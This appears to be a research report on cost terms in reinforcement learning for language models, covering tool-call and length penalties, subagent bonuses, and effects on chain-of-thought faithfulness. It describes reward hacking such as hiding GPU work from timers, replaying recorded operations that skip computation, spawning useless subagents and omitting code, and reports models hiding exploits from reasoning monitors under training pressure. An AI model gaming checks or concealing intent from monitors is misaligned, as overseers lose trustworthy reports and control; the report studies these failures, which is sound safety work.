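When training started from Tongyi-DeepResearch, an existing search agent, tool calls on GAIA fell from 20.6 to 10.6 per question and accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9%. On BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web, calls fell from 63.7 to 47.6 and accuracy rose from 41.0% to 44.7%. The training had a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, but on GAIA the drop in calls came entirely from reinforcement learning.

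The formula has a serious weakness when a model can sometimes guess the answer. If one rollout is correct with no calls, $C_{\min}$ is zero and the formula divides by $\epsilon$, for which Xie and colleagues suggest a value such as 0.00000001. Every correct rollout that used a tool then scores practically zero, the same as a wrong answer, and the lucky guess would get all the reward in its group. Lucky guesses should be rare on questions as obscure as BrowseComp's, but on ordinary questions they could quickly teach an agent to avoid tools.

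### Multiplying value by efficiency

Subtracting a penalty for each tool call can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and each call subtracts 0.1. A correct answer that took 12 calls earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is less than the 0 earned by a wrong answer with no calls. Multiplying the score by a positive efficiency factor avoids this, because a correct answer always earns more than 0 and a wrong answer always earns 0. A developer can also make subtraction safe by keeping the total penalty below 1. With a limit of 20 calls, for instance, the penalty per call would have to be less than 0.05.

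Ye and colleagues wanted this ranking to hold even if failed attempts earned partial credit. Their reward, CARE-PO, is

$$R = \big[\,q + (1 - q)\, b\, E\,\big] \times \big[\,1 + 0.5 \tanh(\gamma(1 - u))\,\big]$$

The first bracket is the delivered value, where $q$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $E$ is the share of the required evidence that the agent found, and $b$ is at most 0.30. The second bracket is the efficiency factor, which falls from 1.5 towards 0.5 as the cost $u$ rises, at a rate set by $\gamma$. A correct answer therefore scores at least 0.5, and a wrong one at most 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45.

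OTC also multiplies correctness by efficiency, yet it still led to tool avoidance. A product ranks every success above every failure, but a strategy that succeeds less often can still earn more on average, as in the example of the beginner. CARE-PO changes that calculation through its definition of cost:

$$u = \frac{\text{calls}}{\text{budget}} + (1 - E)$$

A repeated call counts twice. Before training, a judge model sets each task's budget by cutting a known successful attempt down to its essential steps. Unlike OTC's standard, the budget does not tighten as the agent improves.

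An agent that makes no calls finds no evidence, so its cost is 1, the same as for an agent that finds all the evidence and uses its whole budget. Both get an efficiency factor of 1. In the earlier example, answering from memory still earns 0.40, but a beginner that uses exactly its budget and finds all the evidence now earns at least 0.45, plus partial credit when it fails.

This protection can also reward unnecessary searches. With a budget of three and $\gamma$ at 1, an agent that finds all the evidence in two calls gets a reward of 1.16, while one that already knows the answer and makes no calls gets 1. Ye and colleagues limit the problem by leaving common knowledge off the list of required evidence.

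The last safeguard adds the known successful attempt to each group as an extra rollout. If most of the agent's own attempts fail, the added rollout gets a positive advantage and moves the policy back towards using tools.

CARE-PO also trains one model for two levels of effort, which the user selects in the prompt. Low effort puts a larger penalty on each call. The table gives the success rate and average number of calls on GAIA.

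| Model size | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5% / 8.27 | 28.1% / 4.14 | 31.9% / 5.01 | 31.9% / 7.60 |
| 9 billion | 40.2% / 8.26 | 40.6% / 5.01 | 39.8% / 3.42 | 43.8% / 4.44 |
| 27 billion | 51.3% / 10.66 | 52.1% / 5.57 | 57.4% / 5.20 | 54.7% / 6.12 |

The OTC result for the largest model comes from a checkpoint saved before that model collapsed. With CARE-PO, fewer than 3% of rollouts late in training made no tool calls, at every model size. Raising the effort setting improved accuracy only for the 9-billion-parameter model, so the setting controls the number of calls more reliably than the quality of the answers.

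More than half of the calls saved by the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort came from attempts that would otherwise have run to the 20-call limit, almost all of which failed. The judge classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats, but 21% as necessary. The loss showed up on 2Wiki, a test similar to HotpotQA but with less waste to remove, where the same model's score fell from 75.8% to 63.2%, while the OTC version scored 70.6%. CARE-PO can therefore cut too many calls even when it is not close to collapse.

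It is also unclear which of the safeguards prevented one. Ye and colleagues did not test the fixed budget or the added rollout separately. The penalty for missing evidence is meant to stop an agent from making too few tool calls, but when they removed it from the 9-billion-parameter model's training, the model's calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00.

Models that made fewer tool calls also wrote less, so the work did not simply move into reasoning. At low effort, the 9-billion-parameter model wrote 45% fewer tokens and processed 67% fewer. In *ToolSciVer*, OTC's term halved response length.

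### Waiting time with parallel subagents

A main agent can also save time by splitting a task among subagents that work at once. Counting calls does not show how long the user waits, because ten calls in parallel may take no longer than one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, use three measures of an agent team's work. *Total work* is the number of steps taken by all the agents. The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence. When the main agent starts several subagents together, only the one that takes the most steps adds to this path. The *speedup* is the first divided by the second:

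$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{total work}}{\text{critical path}}$$

Suppose the main agent takes three steps and starts three parallel subagents that take ten steps each. The total work is 33 steps and the critical path is 13, so the speedup is 2.5. Adding a fourth subagent that takes ten useless steps raises the speedup to 3.3, but the user waits just as long.

| Plan | Total work | Critical path | Speedup |
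|---|---|---|---|
| Three subagents, ten steps each | 33 | 13 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus a useless one of ten steps | 43 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Five subagents, six steps each | 33 | 9 | 3.7 |
| Three subagents that need only five steps each | 18 | 8 | 2.3 |

The last plan is the fastest and uses the least compute, but it has the lowest speedup. A reward for speedup would therefore favour useless subagents over efficient ones. Speedup is a ratio of the same form as the one for fast code, but here the agent also controls the numerator, because it decides how much work to run in parallel.

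In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained only the main agent, without rewarding speed. Speedup on BrowseComp rose from 1.35 to 1.42 even though the critical path grew from 403 steps to 422. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.4%.

The paper's own method, LEAD-RL, also rewards only correct answers, but it trains the subagents too. A judge model labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report never receives a negative advantage, even if the team fails, and a harmful report never receives a positive one. The critical path fell to 244 steps and accuracy rose to 73.5%.

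This suggests that better feedback on each subagent's work can save time without a cost term that the model could exploit. But the saving is measured against a model that had already been through supervised training, which had lengthened the critical path from the original model's 251 steps. LEAD-RL mostly reversed that increase, while keeping the large gain in accuracy that supervised training had produced over the original 58.0%.

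### Rewards for working in parallel

Moonshot AI's Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describes a reward that directly encourages parallel work. It trains a main agent to create subagents and divide tasks among them, while the subagents themselves stay fixed. The reward has three parts:

$$R = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last part of the reward scores the result of the whole task. The first part is a bonus for starting subagents, which the team added to prevent *serial collapse*, where the main agent habitually does everything itself. An untrained main agent may divide tasks badly and do better alone. Training would then reinforce working alone, and the agent would get little practice at delegating.

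The bonus led to the opposite problem, *spurious parallelism*. The main agent started many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully, because this raised the reward for parallel work. The second part of the reward is meant to stop this by crediting subtasks that the subagents complete, but a main agent could game this part too by handing out trivial subtasks.

Moonshot's more reliable safeguard is to reduce both bonuses to zero over the course of training. Suppose the bonuses can add up to 0.3. An agent that starts many useless subagents and solves half its tasks earns 0.8, while an agent that works alone and solves 70% earns 0.7. Once the bonuses are gone, the first agent earns 0.5 and the second still earns 0.7. Training then favors working alone, provided that the agent still sometimes tries it.

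For waiting time, Moonshot limits the number of *critical steps* in an episode rather than the total number of steps:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

At each stage $t$, this count adds the main agent's steps to those of its longest-running subagent. In the example above, the useless fourth subagent leaves the count at 13, so the agent gains nothing by starting it. Dividing the same work among five subagents lowers the count to 9. The team also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limit, such as wide searches and large batches of downloads. It did not tell the agent to work in parallel.

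Kimi Team reports that the trained system finished wide searches up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and that its F1 score for the items it found rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, as one would expect if most of the added subagents were useful.

Counting critical steps measures waiting time but not expense. The useless subagent adds ten steps that someone has to pay for but that the limit does not count. This matters more as teams grow. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), Moonshot describes teams of up to 100 subagents for K2.5 and up to 300 for its successor, K2.6. A developer who wants to limit both time and money would need to penalize total work as well. The count also treats every step as equally long, so one slow web page can delay the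 whole team without adding to the count. MiniMax's reward for completion time would include that delay.

An independent test suggests that K2.5 still starts more subagents than it can use well. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had ten models manage subagents on eight kinds of task. K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time through parallel work while running only a moderate number. K2.5's high count could be a remnant of Moonshot's early bonus, but Qwen3.5's largest tested version also ran unusually many subagents, so such a bonus may not be the cause.

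## What models trained to be brief leave out

A length penalty can shorten a model's outputs and preserve its accuracy on mathematics problems, yet still change how it behaves on other tasks. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) points out that developers test methods for shortening reasoning almost entirely on accuracy and token savings, so they may not notice these changes. A model that has learned to be brief might skip parts of a task. It might also stop writing down what led it to an answer, which matters to researchers who read models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

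### Length penalties without collapse

Two studies looked for such side effects using the correct-only penalty that Arora and Zanette designed. It gives a right answer $1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is its length relative to the other right answers. Arora and Zanette do not use GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They compare each of the $n$ rollouts with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

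Halving $\alpha$ therefore halves the gap in advantage between a short right answer and a long one, even when every answer in the group is right.

Arora and Zanette also trained a model with the division, with $\alpha$ set low, at 0.05. Response length fell quickly, and accuracy on the training problems fell with it. This shows that the division can make a mild length penalty harmful, which Lee and colleagues did not test directly.

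In early 2026, two researchers on a short fellowship applied the same reward and advantage calculation to newer models. They trained Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano on about 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's mathematics problems. They also tested Arora and Zanette's published 7-billion-parameter models.

Training did not collapse, and Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy on AIME 2025. That check was coarse, because the model attempted each of the 30 problems only once per checkpoint, so chance alone could easily move the score by nine points. Cutting outputs below about 15% of their original length damaged the model's abilities.

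### Less checking and more shortcuts

Models trained to be brief leave out some of their checking. In their 7-billion-parameter model's answers to MATH-500, Arora and Zanette counted words that signal verifying a result ("check"), going back on a step ("wait") and trying another approach ("alternatively"). The table gives the average count per answer.

| Model | Verifying | Going back | Trying another approach |
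|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6 | 19.1 | 6.3 |
| α = 0.05 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| α = 0.1 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| α = 0.2 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| α = 0.4 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.1 |

A shorter answer has room for fewer of these words, so the counts overstate how much the model's habits changed. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, answers became 36% shorter. Verification words fell by about the same proportion, 33%, while backtracking words fell by 48%.

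In the newer study, "wait" also became rarer per token during training. Among correct answers to the same problem, the longest tended to use "wait" more often per token than the shortest, so rewarding brevity also favoured answers with less backtracking.

On mathematics problems, this may remove mostly padding. To see what happens on other tasks, the pair gave Qwen3-4B a 2,500-token text with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model answered correctly in 94% of attempts by reciting every word. After 100 training steps with $\alpha$ at 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%.

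In half of its wrong attempts, the trained model had considered the text one paragraph at a time and reported no errors. That was eight failures in about 100 attempts, enough to account for most of the drop. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. The model chose the quicker method at the start of its reasoning, so training had changed its plan as well as its wording. It went back to reciting words when the pair told it to work step by step.

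A second task used the Aider refactoring benchmark, which gives the model the code of a class, a group of related functions called methods. The model must turn one method into a standalone function, update any methods that use it, and return the complete code. The pair tested their most compressed model, sampling 50 attempts per task. It had trained for 100 steps with $\alpha$ at 0.4, then 60 more at 0.6.

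The model's success rate fell sharply on two tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, leaving out the methods after that point.

None of the missing methods needed changes. When the pair reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, the model's success rate fully recovered. The model had apparently learned to stop after the last necessary change.

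A judge model that read the reasoning could not predict when the final code would omit methods. The model may not have decided to stop until it was writing the code, or it may have decided earlier without writing that down. Either way, monitoring the reasoning would miss the failure, while comparing the list of methods before and after would easily find it in the output.

### Gaming or a reasonable reading of the task

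The two researchers regard the omission as mild laziness, because the model made every change that mattered. A programmer who asked a colleague for the same edit might be happy with only the changed parts. But the prompt asked for the full, working code, and anyone who replaced the old file with the model's output would lose several methods.

The omission is a failure to follow instructions, but it does not fit this report's definition of gaming. The model trained only on mathematics, so neither the spelling task nor the refactoring task had a reward to exploit. On the training problems, the developers wanted short, correct answers, and the model carried that habit over to tasks where a short answer was not enough.

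If training included refactoring, the reward for incomplete code would depend on the grader. A grader that ran tests on the whole class would give incomplete code no reward, and a length penalty applied only to correct answers would give the model no reason to repeat the shortcut. A grader that checked only the edited function would pass the incomplete code and reward it for being shorter than a complete answer, so a model that learned to leave code out would be gaming the penalty.

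With the penalty, all three models also gave blunt refusals more often and explained their refusals less often on 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception. The share of requests they complied with barely changed. On 100 ordinary user requests, a judge found no clear difference between Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty in made-up facts, confusion, tone or amount of information, though a sample of that size could miss small differences.

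### Whether brief reasoning is still honest

Reasoning is *faithful* if it admits what drove the answer. A common test comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The model answers a multiple-choice question, then sees it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably changed its answer, and the tester checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

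$$\text{faithfulness} = P(\text{reasoning acknowledges the hint} \mid \text{answer switches to the hinted option})$$

Arora and Zanette ran this test on about 5,000 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "Professor". The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.622. The models trained with a length penalty scored 0.583, 0.480, 0.518 and 0.515 as $\alpha$ rose from 0.05 to 0.4. A model without extended reasoning scored 0.301. Arora and Zanette conclude that greater compression generally makes reasoning less faithful.

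The lowest score came at $\alpha$ = 0.1, so the trend is less regular than that conclusion suggests. The published scores also don't include a model trained with $\alpha$ at zero, so further training on mathematics could explain some of the fall.

The newer study found the opposite, that faithfulness rose as the penalty got stronger. The main difference is how it counted acknowledgements of the hint. A judge model marked reasoning as faithful only if the model being tested presented the hint as a reason for its answer. With a keyword search, reasoning also counts as faithful if the model mentions the professor's view and then decides to work independently.

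The pair found both trends in Arora and Zanette's published models. When they tested whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, all but one model scored within the margin of error of the original scores. When they required the answer to depend on the hint, faithfulness rose as the penalty increased.

As an invented example, suppose the original model mentions the hint in 62 of 100 switched answers, openly relying on it in 20 and dismissing it in 42. After training, it mentions the hint in 52, openly relying on it in 30 and dismissing it in 22. The keyword score falls from 0.62 to 0.52 while the judged score rises from 0.20 to 0.30, so the two findings can both be true.

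Judged dependence measures honesty better than a keyword search, which gives full credit to a model that switches to the professor's answer while misleadingly claiming to have reasoned independently. However, openly relying on a professor's opinion may itself be a shortcut. A briefer model could score higher because it defers to the hint and says so, where the original model would have written a long argument for the same answer.

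The score also covers only questions on which the model switches, and training may change which questions those are. Rates differed considerably depending on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the pair had to try several positions to reproduce the earlier scores. They mainly used the middle, which made the models switch most often. Scores from the two studies are therefore hard to compare directly, and the trend within each is more informative.

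### What shorter outputs do not explain

The original model's shorter answers might already have been more faithful than its longer ones, in which case training could raise the score just by producing more short answers. Anthropic had linked shorter reasoning to greater faithfulness, which gave the pair the idea that a length penalty might increase faithfulness. They did not think this was obvious, and the result surprised them.

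To test this explanation, they grouped Qwen3-4B's switched answers by length and measured the original model's faithfulness in each group. They then calculated what its overall score would be if its answers had the trained model's lengths.

For example, suppose the original model writes equal numbers of short and long answers, and is faithful in 60% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones. Its overall faithfulness score is 50%. If the trained model writes short answers 80% of the time, the change in length alone predicts a score of 56%. If the trained model actually scores 65%, the change in length predicts six of the 15 points gained and leaves nine, or 60% of the gain, unexplained.

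In the real data, length left 59% of the gain unexplained at the strongest penalty, and it may not have caused the other 41% either. At most lengths, models trained with a stronger penalty were more faithful than others compared at the same length.

A second test supported the same conclusion. Each time a model switched its answer, the pair asked it whether the hint had been a significant input, then asked it to confirm that it had not relied on the hint. They asked both questions to correct for a tendency to answer yes. When the reasoning had mentioned the hint, the model trained with a length penalty was more likely than the original model to acknowledge the hint's influence. This was still true when both models read reasoning written by the original model.

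The pair did not find a convincing cause. Answers with more backtracking were more faithful than others of the same length, but among answers that followed the hint, the overall rate of backtracking was about the same with and without the penalty. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help in cases like this.

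The trend may not continue under heavier compression. Every model tested was most faithful within a similar range of answer lengths and less faithful when its answers were shorter. In the extreme case, a model that writes no reasoning cannot acknowledge a hint in it. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy.

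### Predicting and monitoring a model

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of penalties. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B in three ways: with ThinkPrune's token limit, with L1's target length in the prompt, and with Kimi's penalty, which compares the lengths of rollouts for the same problem. They tested the L1 models at three target lengths, for a total of 15 settings.

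Their measure of faithfulness asks whether the reasoning helps someone predict the model's other answers. A second model sees the first model's answer about, say, one patient, and predicts its answer about a similar patient. It does this without the reasoning and then with it. The score is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

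where $a$ is the share of correct predictions and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 33%.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but greater compression did not always mean a larger loss.

| Model and method | Reduction in reasoning length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
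| Qwen3-4B, Kimi's penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Kimi's penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

ThinkPrune also shortened reasoning by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without lowering the score.

Most of the losses came from inconsistent answers. If a model gives its most common answer only 90% of the time, nobody can predict its answers with more than 90% accuracy, and in the example above the highest possible score falls from 100% to 67%. Across the 15 settings, the change in score correlated much more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

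For example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its reasoning still presented a prediabetic level as the main risk factor, although its answers no longer reliably followed it. The score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

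This is more a problem of reliability than of concealment, since a model can give different answers to the same question without hiding its reasons. It is also unclear how much of the problem came from the length penalties, because none of the 15 settings included a model trained on the same mathematics problems without pressure on length.

To measure *monitorability*, the team tested whether another model could detect from the reasoning alone that something in the prompt had changed the answer. Some prompts revealed the user's opinions, directly or through material such as emails. Others included a medical question with an added sentence claiming that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer.

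This is closer to the hint test, and the results were better. The trained models acknowledged such influences about as often as the originals, although very heavy compression could reduce monitorability. The size of the reduction depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, so a model could write longer reasoning than another and still be much harder to monitor.

If an acknowledgement takes only a sentence, the way the length penalty scales could explain why monitorability suffers mainly under heavy compression. Under Arora and Zanette's reward with $\alpha$ at 0.4, suppose that the lengths of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens. Adding a 20-token acknowledgement to an answer of average length then lowers its reward by about 0.002. If training later reduces the standard deviation to 50 tokens, the same acknowledgement lowers the reward by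 about 0.04, so the pressure to drop it is 20 times as strong. This doesn't explain why relative length matters more than absolute length.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. The evidence so far supports that concern mainly in the extreme case, where a penalty removes the reasoning altogether and leaves a monitor nothing to read. This might eventually happen on tasks that a model can do without reasoning.

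But longer reasoning is not necessarily easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer outputs during training may reduce the monitorability gains from training, even when the extra length improves performance. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) treats faithfulness and efficiency as separate properties and trains models for each. Training for efficiency saved many tokens, but training for faithfulness brought only modest gains, so faithfulness may be harder to improve.

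### Penalties on what the reasoning says

A penalty on the content of reasoning pressures a model to hide things much more directly than a length penalty does. Suppose two rollouts take the same shortcut, but the reasoning mentions it in only one. A length penalty treats them almost alike, but a penalty triggered by the mention gives the other rollout a higher reward, so training makes the model less likely to mention shortcuts.

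Google used a small existing training run, which did not contribute to any production model, to estimate how direct pressure affects a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

Words associated with exploiting the reward became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that suggest exploits became 26% more common. The share of exploits that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of exploits stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

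If the 26% rise reflects the number of exploits, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46, so the reasoning looked cleaner even though the model was exploiting more.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that basing part of the reward on a monitor's assessment of agents' reasoning could improve their behaviour when optimisation pressure was light. Under stronger pressure, the agents kept exploiting the reward and hid their intent. The paper suggests that, to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, developers may have to leave it out of the reward and accept some loss of performance or alignment.

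Penalizing only the output is safer, but it can still make the reasoning less revealing. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. A developer could penalize code with missing methods without grading the reasoning, but would still need to check whether the reasoning remained informative.

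## Are cost terms easier to exploit than quality terms?

In all seven cases, training changed a measured cost in a way developers did not want, but only some are examples of gaming.

| Case | What the reward measured | What the model did | Gaming or failed training | Best-supported fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Tokens in the output | Stopped reasoning and guessed | Some runs of each | Penalize only correct answers, allow some extra length, and ease off when accuracy falls |
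| Token limit | Whether the answer fit | Answered before it had finished reasoning | A trade-off if the developer wanted shorter answers, otherwise gaming | Suspend the limit on problems the model rarely solves |
| Bonus for non-thinking answers | Whether the first token closed the thinking block | Reasoned in the answer instead | Gaming | Limit the answer's length separately for each question |
| Bonus for length | Tokens, with more earning more | Repeated itself | Gaming | Reward length only where longer answers are more accurate |
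| Speed of generated code | Time between two markers | Hid work from the timer | Gaming | Protect the timer and cap the reward |
| Tool calls and subagents | Number of calls, or of subagents started | Avoided tools, or started useless subagents | Avoiding tools can be either; useless subagents are gaming | Fix a budget for each task, and phase out bonuses for subagents |
| Brevity learned on mathematics | Tokens on mathematics problems | Left out code on other tasks | Neither | Check that the output is complete |

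So not all seven of these cases are examples of exploited cost terms. Several models that stopped reasoning ended up with less reward than before, the model that left out code had no reward to exploit on that task, and the length bonus did not penalize token use.

Five features of cost terms might still make them easy to exploit. Each fits some of the cases better than others.

### Direct control over cost

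A language model can always write less because it selects each token and can stop at any point, but it can't always produce a correct answer. Training should therefore improve the reward for brevity sooner than the reward for correctness.

Liu and colleagues saw this in their *GDPO* experiments, where a correct answer earned one point and staying within 4,000 tokens earned another. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward dipped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length to three-quarters or a half changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of one quarter clearly weakened the limit's effect.

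A reward can be easy to earn without being easy to exploit. Under GRPO, the share of the larger model's AMC answers that ran over the limit fell from 57.2% to 0.6% and accuracy rose slightly, so the saving was real. But on the harder AIME problems, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%.

A model directly controls how much it writes and how often it calls tools, which helps explain the results with length penalties, token limits and tool calls. Direct control does not explain the exploits in generated code, because a model can reduce a program's measured runtime only by writing a faster program or interfering with the measurement.

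### A minimum that requires no work

A model can minimize length by giving an empty answer and minimize tool calls by making none, in both cases without attempting the task. This is consistent with the models that guessed, the agents that stopped using tools, and the wolf that ran into the rock.

It does not fit the hybrid models. They could have earned their bonus with the fewest tokens by answering directly, but they wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning after closing the thinking block. It does not fit the generated code either, because a program that did nothing would fail the comparison of outputs and earn no reward.

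The same weakness can affect rewards unrelated to cost. *What Broke & Why* describes an agent that received separate rewards for certain behaviours, whether or not its answer was right. At step 1,302, its total reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The guide argues that changing the reward weights would only move the exploit elsewhere, and recommends rewarding the behaviours only when the answer is correct.

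Liu and colleagues tested this remedy by making their length reward depend on correctness. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, even though 29.2% of answers were now too long. The remedy therefore helps, but it does not always prevent collapse, as Lee and colleagues found with their second seed.

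### Costs that vary when correctness does not

A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, so all the rollouts in a group often get the same correctness score, but their lengths almost always differ. In a group where every rollout is correct, only the cost term affects training. With groups of 16, this happens 3% of the time if the model solves the problem 80% of the time, and 44% of the time if it solves it 95% of the time, so the cost term's influence grows as the model improves.

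This fits the length penalties that kept shortening answers until accuracy fell, and the penalties on tool calls, which still give rollouts different rewards when every answer is right. It applies less to hidden reasoning, because the bonus for non-thinking answers depended only on the mode and the answer.

The strength of the effect depends on the training algorithm. Arora and Zanette's models lost accuracy quickly when trained with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but kept most of it without that step.

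Quality terms can also differ between equally good answers. A reward model that scores answers on a continuous scale will rarely give two of them exactly the same score, so training can favour one over the other because of an irrelevant difference in style.

### Measurements that miss the real cost

Some exploits raise the reward without reducing the cost the developer cares about. AutoThink's reward depended on the first token, regardless of where the model did its reasoning. CUDA-L1's timer measured only one stream, although the program could use others. Kimi K2.5's early bonus counted every subagent that started, including useless ones.

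Lin and colleagues describe a subtler case from Nvidia. PyTorch can record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it later. In one submission, the program did its calculation during the recording, but the recorded sequence didn't include it. The calculation left the correct output in memory, so the program passed the correctness test, and the timed replays then did no work.

Even an accurate runtime can be a poor measure of efficiency. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10 on logarithmic scales) between a program's speedup over the PyTorch original and its distance from the hardware limit. A program could run ten times as fast as the original and still take more than ten times the minimum time possible on the hardware. *RealisticTritonBench* adds that a kernel's speed on its own often tracks its speed in a complete AI framework but is not equivalent to it.

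The models used fewer tokens and made fewer calls, and both were counted accurately, so faulty measurement does not explain why the models stopped reasoning or using tools.

### Quality checks that accept too little

If a grader accepts incomplete or inaccurate work, a cost term rewards the model for doing the least work that will pass. Without the cost term, that work would earn the same reward as a better answer.

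At Nvidia, the most common exploit was calculating at lower precision than the task required. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that METR found exploits in almost 100% of attempts to speed up a training script. A program could pass this task by copying the original trained model.

Better checks seem to remove most of these exploits. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested generated kernels on hidden inputs and compared their speed with a corrected baseline. Two language models then audited the 453 kernels that still passed as correct and faster. Both models flagged the same six, of which four were exploits and two were legitimate. One model also flagged eight kernels that used incorrect algebra but happened to pass the hidden tests.

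A model can also exploit a weak check when the reward has no cost term. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were prompted to look for ways to pass the checks on 1,860 tasks without solving them as intended. A second round of testing confirmed that 331 of the tasks were exploitable. The most common exploit, a hollow implementation that passes the check without doing the intended work, appeared in 2,243 of the 3,632 exploits. Because the prompt asked for exploits, these figures show how weak the checks were but not how often models would exploit them unprompted.

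Weak checks do not explain the collapse on mathematics problems. The graders marked the wrong answers as wrong, and accuracy fell.

### Strong incentives for an easily measured task

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage when they could measure part of the work and pay for it. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes argue that teachers would spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

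In the model, a worker puts effort $t_1$ into a task that the employer can measure and $t_2$ into one that it cannot. The work is worth $B(t_1, t_2)$ to the employer, and the effort costs the worker $C(t_1, t_2)$. The worker receives a fixed sum plus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. If the worker is indifferent to risk and does some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, the best rate is

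$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the marginal values of effort on each task. The fraction, built from second derivatives of $C$, is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort.

Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 on the measured task and 3 on the unmeasured one. If an extra unit of measured effort displaces 0.2 units of unmeasured effort, the best incentive rate for the measured task is 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. If it displaces 0.5 units, the best rate is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the employer should discourage the measured work even though it is valuable in itself.

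Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the idea to home repairs. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but attention to detail is harder to measure. In their model, if the job is worthless without that attention, any bonus for speed draws all the builder's effort away from detail, so fixed pay is best. Commercial construction contracts often do include incentives to finish on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to standardized work, which lets the buyer specify and monitor quality.

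For AI training, the model predicts that a penalty on tokens or time is safest when the quality term covers most of what the developer wants. When important qualities go unmeasured, the penalty should be weak or absent. For example, a developer should not combine a strong length penalty with a grader that checks only the edited function.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can restrict competing activities instead of changing the worker's pay. Nvidia's ban on additional GPU streams is one such restriction. It removes a way to fake speed but doesn't weaken the incentive to write fast code.

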